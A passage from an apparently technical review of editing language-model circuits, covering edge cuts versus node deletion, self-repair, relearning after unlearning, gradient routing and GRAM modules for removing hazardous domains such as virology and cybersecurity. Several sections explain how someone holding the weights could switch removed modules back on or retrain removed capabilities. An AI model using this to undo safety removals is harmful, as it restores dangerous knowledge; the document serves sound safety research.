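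Lei and colleagues trained the model to separate its circuits for different patterns before editing it. On the easiest problems, the score for preserving other patterns was 94.3, compared with 84.9 for ordinary low-rank fine-tuning. On the hardest, it was 94.4, compared with 92.3. These results fit the idea that overlap between circuits causes interference. However, the method also penalises changes to predictions that were already correct, and no test isolates the effect of separating the circuits.

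An editor could use the distance to decide which abilities to test most carefully after a cut, but this would be an extrapolation because these edits fine-tuned the weights and cut no edges. The editor would also have to use the same scoring method throughout. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 (1 means identical), while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

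### Unfamiliar inputs

An edit can also do damage by creating combinations of internal values that no input could produce. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation may do this, and that models can respond erratically. They recommend not setting values to zero, keeping the normalisation scale at its original value, or patching single paths instead of whole components.

A partial cut changes fewer inputs than deletion does, but it can make them more unusual. Deletion removes the region's signal from the residual stream for every later component, whereas a partial cut removes the region's output only from the stream that the chosen component receives. That stream still contains everything that other components computed from the missing output.

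The difference between cutting and deleting a region matters most when a later component partly cancels the region's output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports such cancellation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, where late MLP blocks often lowered the score of the token that earlier layers favoured. Suppose a region writes $r$ and an MLP block responds by writing $-0.7r$. A later component that reads both normally receives $0.3r$. Deleting the region also removes the MLP block's response, so the reader receives nothing. Cutting only the edge from the region to the reader leaves that response in place, so the reader receives $-0.7r$, which is more than twice as large as its normal input and has the opposite sign. (This example is a derivation, not a published result.) Before keeping a cut, an editor should therefore compare the reader's new input with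 the inputs it normally receives on ordinary text.

### Self-repair

Later components often make up for part of what a deletion removes. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They gave the Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with values from other prompts. When they did this to an important layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and the late MLP blocks suppressed it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. They occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

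Rushing and Nanda showed that the effect also occurs with single heads and ordinary text, although it is partial and very uneven. For the same head, the rest of the model might restore the whole contribution on one token, more than the whole on another and almost nothing on a third. They found that, besides normalisation, small groups of neurons accounted for much of the compensation. Many of these neurons normally suppress the head's signal and do so less once the head is deleted. The neurons involved vary by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens they examined, so deleting a fixed set of compensating neurons along with the head would often miss those compensating on a given token.

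Suppression also explains part of the effect on the names task in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled the three main heads that copy the right name, two heads that normally lower that name's score accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

More recent work goes further and questions whether "repair" is the right word. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting these neurons, they varied the signal in steps. At a dose of $\lambda=1$, a neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda=-1$, it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and $\lambda=0$ is halfway between. They found that the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the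 verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r=0.5$ and $\gamma_r=-1$ (invented numbers). The unit normally opposes the verdict by 0.5, but it supports the verdict by 0.5 at $\lambda=0$ and by 1.5 at $\lambda=-1$. The unit already counteracts the signal in the normal model, and ablation removes that signal. An experimenter who compared only the normal and ablated models would wrongly conclude that the unit became active to compensate for the ablation.

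Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights with a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for a model's units in general. The study also covers only one task, with a one-word answer. If the straight-line relationship holds more widely, weakening a signal instead of removing it would not avoid compensation, because the later units would respond to any reduction, however small.

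Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in this study, whereas Rushing and Nanda estimated about 30%. The figures needn't conflict, because they come from different interventions. Replacing one neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement may barely change the length of the residual stream, while removing a head's output often shortens it.

The amount of self-repair also seems to depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured it on the names task in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They disabled enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the test while holding the main compensating heads at their original outputs. The table shows how much each model's preference for the right name fell, in logits.

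| Model | Contribution removed | Fall, heads free to respond | Fall, compensating heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

In the three smallest models, the preference for the right name rose slightly after the deletion. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it fell by about two thirds of the lost contribution. This difference arises partly because the smaller models suppress the right name more strongly before the deletion, so there is more suppression to release. The suppressing heads lower the preference by about 25% of its normal size in the 410-million-parameter model and by about 5% in the 12-billion-parameter model.

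This suggests that deletion may remove an unwanted behaviour more effectively in a large model than a test on a small one would predict, but is also more likely to damage useful behaviour there. However, the evidence comes from one task built from sentence templates, and McGrath and colleagues found much stronger compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model when they disabled whole layers while it processed factual prompts.

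### When a cut provokes less self-repair

Gupta and colleagues divide the effect of a deletion into parts that add up exactly:

$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

$H$ is the fall in the model's preference, and $D$ is the direct contribution that the deletion removes. $R$ is the amount restored by weaker suppression, $B$ is the net response of all other components, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, for example, disabling ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32, other components contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the rest.

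If an editor cuts only the edges from these heads to the model's final output, every other component receives its original input, so $R$ and $B$ are zero and the fall is $D-N$. In the 410M model, deleting the heads left the behaviour intact, but this cut should weaken it by roughly 0.8 logits. No experiment described so far has tested this prediction. The last column of the table gives some indirect support, because the preference fell by 0.728 when the compensating heads couldn't respond.

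A small example, derived here rather than taken from published work, shows how the result depends on which edges are cut. A region adds 1 to the score of an unwanted token. A suppressor receives the region's signal and subtracts 0.7 from the score. A backup component adds 0.2 only if the region's signal is missing from its input.

| Edges cut and filled with zero | Region | Suppressor | Backup | Total score |
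|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All three (same as deletion) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| To the output | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| To the suppressor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| To the backup | 1 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| To the output and the suppressor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the region barely changes the score, because the suppressor stops subtracting from it and the backup starts adding to it. Cutting the edge to the output avoids both responses but makes the model less likely to produce the token than if the region had never existed. Cutting the edge to the suppressor makes the unwanted behaviour more than three times as strong. Only cutting the edges to both the output and the suppressor, while leaving the backup's input intact, removes the region's influence on the score exactly.

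Cutting off part of a network should cause less self-repair than deleting it when the components that would compensate keep their original inputs. This is easiest to arrange near the end of the network, where few components remain to respond to the cut's indirect effects.

A cut can also leave more compensation in place than deletion does. Some backup components may need the region's signal to produce the behaviour. Deleting the region would disable them along with the main route, but cutting only the main route would leave them working.

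In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads only, and compared this cut with disabling the retrieval heads completely. The backup heads' contribution rose when the retrieval heads were disabled, but hardly changed or fell slightly after the cut. Losing the direct signal was evidently not enough to activate the backup heads, so they must also depend on changes that reach them through other components. This supports the idea that a narrow cut can avoid triggering backups, and suggests that the backup in the small example is too simple. The experiment doesn't show that the cut is the better edit, because the cut left the retrieval heads' own contribution to the answer in place and so wasn't an attempt to stop the behaviour.

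### What a fair comparison would need

None of the studies covered so far compares the side effects of cutting edges with those of deleting nodes when both edits remove the same behaviour from the same model equally well. The edits must be equally effective for the comparison to be fair, because a weaker edit usually has fewer side effects whatever its type.

A good starting point would be to train a node mask and an edge mask on the same examples, a test that *Circuit Breaking* left out. Both masks should use the same replacement values. The experimenter would adjust them until they suppress the behaviour equally well on new examples before comparing their other effects on the model.

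The new examples matter because the edge mask has an advantage on its training data. Any deletion can be reproduced by a set of cuts, so ignoring any penalty for the number of cuts, the best edge mask does at least as well as the best node mask on that data. The edge mask also has far more switches to adjust, so it can overfit more easily.

The comparison should then measure at least the following:

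- Accuracy on unrelated tasks, with some whose circuits are close to the target's and some whose circuits are far away. An average over many distant tasks could hide serious damage to a nearby one.
- Performance on text that resembles the target but is acceptable, such as a quoted insult, or a proper refusal if the target is a backdoor that causes refusals.
- The quality of long generations. Small faults add up when a model writes one token after another. If an edit gives each token a 0.1% chance of derailing the text, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of going wrong, but a test of single tokens would hardly detect it.
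- The effect of random cuts and deletions of equal size, repeated several times, to check that the choice of connections matters.

Random cuts used as a control should match the edit in both the number of edges and their position in the network, because deleting an early head blocks far more edges than deleting a late one. A large circuit may leave too few components for a matched control. Li and Subramani matched their controls to each circuit's mix of heads and MLP blocks, but a circuit that contains 24 of a model's 26 MLP blocks leaves only two for the control.

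Edits that block the same number of edges can change the inputs to later components by very different amounts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in a vision model by also disturbing the network at the same place and by the same amount, but in a way unrelated to what the deleted block computed. The network's compensation for the deletion depended on what the block computed, not on the size of the disturbance. A similar control for a cut would show how much of the damage comes from losing the signal and how much from giving later components an unfamiliar input.

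The experimenter should also record how later components respond to each edit, and repeat the test in models of several sizes, since self-repair in a small model may not predict self-repair in a large one. If the two edits do similar damage, deletion would be more practical because it takes less compute to run and is easier to save.

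## Training detachable parts, and whether a removed function returns

Cutting a region's connections leaves its weights in the model, where someone can study them, reconnect them or use them as a starting point for training the behaviour back in. This can be an advantage or a risk, depending mostly on who controls the model.

### What a cut leaves behind

Cutting off a region, unlike deleting it, lets a developer who runs the model on its own servers reopen the edges for a customer with permission, or undo the cut if it damages something else. The region also keeps responding to its inputs, so the developer can log when it becomes active. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) suggests this kind of monitoring for parts of a network that hold a known capability.

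Control over the weights also helps when later training weakens an edit. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compared several methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge and found none that withstood fine-tuning. But a company that fine-tunes models for customers can reapply the edit afterwards. Reapplying it lowered scores even in models trained directly on the removed material. A cut made at run time is even easier to reapply, although it won't help if the network has learned another way to perform the function.

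The case for deletion is strongest when other people have the weights, because they can run the model without the cut, which takes no training. Even if they leave the cut in place, an intact region can make the behaviour much easier to relearn. A small example, derived here and not taken from a published result, shows this. A region outputs 1 when a dangerous topic appears and 0 otherwise, and sends this signal to a harmful reader and a useful reader. The useful reader copies the signal and has a connection to the harmful reader with a weight of 0. An editor permanently cuts the edge from the region to the harmful reader.

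Now someone trains the model on the dangerous topic, with a gradient of −1 at the harmful reader's input and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step raises the unused weight by 0.1. If the gradient stayed the same, ten steps would restore the whole signal by a route the mask doesn't cover. If the editor had deleted the region, the useful reader would output 0 and that weight would have no gradient, so training would first have to build a new detector.

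Deletion also protects against mistakes, because no faulty setting can switch a deleted region back on. But this works only if the information isn't also stored elsewhere in the network, which is risky to assume after ordinary training.

### Relearning after ordinary training

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied small language models fine-tuned to label names in text, such as those of people and places. They ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, zeroed the weights of the top half and retrained the model on the same task. Zeroing lowered DistilBERT's F1 score, where 1 means perfect labelling, from 0.937 to 0.034, and two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. The concept reappeared mainly in earlier layers, often in neurons that had already responded to something similar.

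The result shows that zeroing neurons can give little protection, but not how much of the old knowledge survived. The retraining used the full dataset for the task, and an undamaged network could have learned the task from that data anyway. The main comparison was with pruning random neurons, which did more damage in DistilGPT2 than pruning the neurons for place names.

A more revealing test is to retrain a model on part of what it has lost and check whether the rest comes back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts. Fine-tuning them on 10% or 30% of the facts substantially restored the others, which suggests the models still contained them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless training data can bring back forgotten content even when the data doesn't include it.

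*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the return of removed functions, using networks that encode logical clauses. It compared the weight changes from erasing a clause with those from later training. Even training on unrelated clauses moved the weights in almost the opposite direction to the erasure.

Newer methods slow this recovery but don't prevent it. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a model edited with LOCUS scored 58.4% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology after 100 steps of further training, compared with 64.5% for a model edited with a simpler method. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

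### Controlling where a network learns

If ordinary training scatters a capability through a network, a developer can instead try to control where the network stores it. Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing for this purpose. An edge cut blocks a signal on its way forward through the network, whereas gradient routing blocks the gradient on its way back during training. For a node $v$ that feeds nodes $u$, the routed gradient is

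$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

The developer chooses the weights $\alpha_{vu}$ separately for each training example. If they are all 1, training proceeds as usual. Setting some to 0 stops part of the network from learning from that example, though that part still helps make the prediction.

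The researchers made a capability removable by adding extra neurons and routing the unwanted data to them during training. They then deleted those neurons. The method worked even when they had labelled only some of the unwanted data, an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons predict a topic well, they also reduce the errors on unlabelled text about it, which leaves the other neurons less to learn.

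In the largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, training routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology papers by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. A little training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After some retraining on virology as well, the loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text.

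Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea as selective gradient masking. In each layer of a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training on text labelled as biology updated only those parts. For some of the other text, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining text updated the whole model as usual.

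After removing the reserved parts, the researchers trained the model on biology again and counted the steps until it matched a model trained normally on all the data. It took 350 steps, the same as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that was edited after training, using a standard unlearning method called RMU, took only 50. Using reserved parts made the model slightly worse, by about as much as training it with 5% less computation.

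### How GRAM works

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, extend this approach to several capabilities at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. For their 800-million-parameter model, it works as follows:

1. Before training, add a small group of neurons, called a module, to every MLP block for each sensitive domain. The general part of each block has 6,400 neurons and each module has 640.
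2. On text from a sensitive domain, run the general network together with that domain's module. Always update the module, but update the general weights only half the time.
3. On general text, always update the general weights. One time in five, also switch on and update a random module, so that the network gets used to running with or without it.
4. After training, choose which modules each user gets. Switch the others off or delete them.

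If $E_1$ is the general part of an MLP block and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the modules, the block's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),\qquad m_1=1,$$

where each other switch $m_i$ is 0 or 1. Switching a module off blocks its output to every reader, which is equivalent to deleting it except that the weights are still there to switch on again. As with TopKLoRA's sparse adapter, zero is a safe replacement value because the network often ran without the module during training.

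When sensitive text updates the general weights more often, the model learns sensitive topics better, but switching off a topic's module removes less of what it learned. Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off with a "compute ratio". A score of 0.5 means that the model predicts a type of text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through training, and 1 means that it matches the finished ordinary model. They trained small models on children's stories and treated some topics as sensitive. When sensitive stories never updated the general weights, the score was 0.88 on topics whose modules were on and 0.69 on topics whose modules were off. When sensitive stories always updated the general weights, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89.

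### GRAM compared with other methods

The benchmark for removal is data filtering, which means training a separate model without the unwanted data. Roland and colleagues also tested LoRA adapters, trained on top of a filtered model, and MaxEnt, which edits a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

The first comparison used two million stories on 48 topics and models with about 26 million parameters. Four of the topics had modules. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring noise outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The table gives average compute ratios.

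| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A filtered model, which never saw a topic in training, still scores 0.78 on it, because most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary language. Its score is therefore a better reference point than zero. GRAM closely matches the filtered model both before and after retraining on the removed topics. MaxEnt removed less to begin with, and retraining closed about 89% of its remaining gap to the ordinary model, compared with 38% for GRAM and 41% for filtering (calculated from the scores before rounding). LoRA's low scores on removed topics are weaker evidence of selective removal, because its model was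 also worse at general stories.

The 800-million-parameter models were trained on web text, computer code and scientific papers. The four removable domains, which together made up only 1% of the data, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA again gave results close to those of filtering on general text, retained domains and removed domains. After further training on the removed domains, the MaxEnt models regained most of the lost ability, while the filtered, GRAM and LoRA models regained less of it. GRAM covered all five combinations of domains in this comparison with one training run, instead of the five that filtering needed.

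The pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed domains widened with size, and GRAM and LoRA performed much like the filtered models. Resistance to relearning also grew, but the researchers used the same amount of relearning data at every size, which was a much smaller fraction of the larger models' training data. An attacker who used more data on larger models might do better. The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. In their summary of the work, Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at the removed capabilities, in absolute terms, than the smaller ones.

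GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared in a test with 400-million-parameter models where half of the training data had no labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general, so the main network learned from any sensitive text in it. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained the whole network on it. With all the modules switched off afterwards, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods, but its score on general text was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Absorption probably explains the result, though Roland and colleagues did not test this directly. Real labelling errors are unlikely to be random, and it could be harder to compensate for a classifier that consistently misses one kind of dangerous text.

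Four modules allow sixteen configurations, and the main comparison covered the five with at most one module on. Roland and colleagues also switched on all four, a combination never used in training. The model performed the same on virology as with the virology module alone, whereas adding four LoRA adapters together made performance worse in every domain. They could also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. Raising that number gradually restored the capability and left performance on general text unchanged.

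Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that none of the company's production models use GRAM and that they may never do so. Nobody yet knows how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. Some harmful capabilities may also overlap so much with useful ones that no module could hold one without the other.

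### Switching off and deleting are not always interchangeable

GRAM gives each domain its own neurons, so deleting one module doesn't affect the others. Separate neurons would be impractical for millions of sources, so Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) let sources share them in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 general neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article switches on its own pseudo-random set of 100 from the pool.

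Facts found in only one article tend to end up in that article's set of neurons, because fewer other articles interfere with those neurons. To make the model forget an article, the developer stops using its set. In the tests, the program used the set of the most similar article instead. The model then lost facts that only the forgotten article contained but kept facts that other articles shared, much like a model retrained without that article.

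Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can also zero the article's neurons permanently. This affects other articles too, because they share those neurons. Their design implies that each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles, and that deleting one article's set removes on average only 1.25 of the 100 neurons each other article uses. But 55 such deletions would remove half the pool. Blocking only the unwanted combination avoids this damage because the neurons stay in place. Cutting one edge of a component that has several uses, instead of deleting the component, has the same advantage.

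The relearning test used a second model, which had learned the Harry Potter books as a single source. With the books' neurons off, the model relearned the text at about the same rate as one that had never seen it. Fewer than ten training steps reversed a standard unlearning method. But this result applies only if the attacker leaves those neurons off. The program generates each source's set of neurons from its identifier, so someone with the weights and the identifier could switch them on. Anyone who releases such a model and wants the content gone has to delete the neurons, even though this damages what the model learned from other sources.

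### What this implies for edges cut after ordinary training

The relearning tests described here involve neurons, modules and edited weights, not cut edges, so applying them to cuts requires some inference. Cutting has an advantage over methods like MaxEnt because it changes no weights, so later training has no small change to reverse, and a permanent mask keeps the edge closed. However, cutting leaves the region and everything that learned to work with it intact.

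In the models trained on children's stories, switching off a module left a compute ratio of 0.89 on its topic when sensitive stories always updated the general weights, as in ordinary training. Retraining raised this to 0.97, almost the same as for MaxEnt. The method of removal was the same as in the successful GRAM models, but the capability had already spread to the rest of the network. In a separate test with 100-million-parameter models, replacing GRAM's modules with LoRA adapters made little difference as long as the training procedure stayed the same. Resistance to relearning therefore seems to depend on where in the network the model learned the capability, which can't be changed by editing the model after training.

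Cuts made after ordinary training probably suppress most capabilities instead of removing them. Bayazit and colleagues found that almost entirely different sets of weights could suppress the same facts in GPT-2, which is consistent with this. Narrow behaviours that depend on a single route may be an exception. To test whether a behaviour has been removed or only suppressed, an experimenter could cut a region's edges in one copy of a model and delete the region in another, keep the cut and the deletion in place during further training, and count the steps until the behaviour returns. The experimenter could then compare these counts with the number of steps needed by a model that had never learned the behaviour.

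### Concentrating a behaviour in an existing model

GRAM has to start before the model has learned anything. Senthil Kumar's Circuit Condensation instead trains an existing model to carry a behaviour through fewer edges. It begins with every edge open and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Close the 30% that matter least, replacing their signals with those from a corrupted prompt.
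3. Train a small adapter, with the original weights frozen, until the reduced network's predictions match the original model's as closely as possible.
4. Keep the result if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, go back and try a smaller cut.

The adapter learns to match the original model's full range of predictions, not just the right answer, because training on the answer alone could teach it a new way to do the task through the remaining edges.

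Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, and were smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations. Running the same search without the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights.

A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, so anyone editing the network also needs to know whether the behaviour stops when only the circuit's few edges are cut. Senthil Kumar tested this and compared the result with cutting the same number of random edges. The table shows median accuracy.

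| Behaviour | Before the cut | Circuit's edges cut | Random edges cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person (indirect object) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Completing Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

On the names task, guessing would score 0.50, so the cut removed nearly all of the ability. The scores of 0.00 are worse than guessing, perhaps because the replacement signals inserted wrong answers, as in the task about athletes.

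All of these figures come from the adapted models. The edges in the condensed circuits also ranked highly in the original models, but cutting them there might leave other routes working. On the names task in GPT-2, condensation dropped three of the eight known backup heads.

An editor could in principle condense an unwanted behaviour into a few edges and then cut them. Condensing one behaviour left the circuits for the other three about the same size, which suggests that the training is fairly specific. But the training also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by a median of 9%, and the cutting test didn't measure how the cut affected other behaviours. The editor would also have to train the model to preserve the unwanted behaviour before removing it. Since the original weights stay frozen beneath the adapter, anyone who could remove the adapter would recover the original network, with the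 behaviour spread over its former connections.
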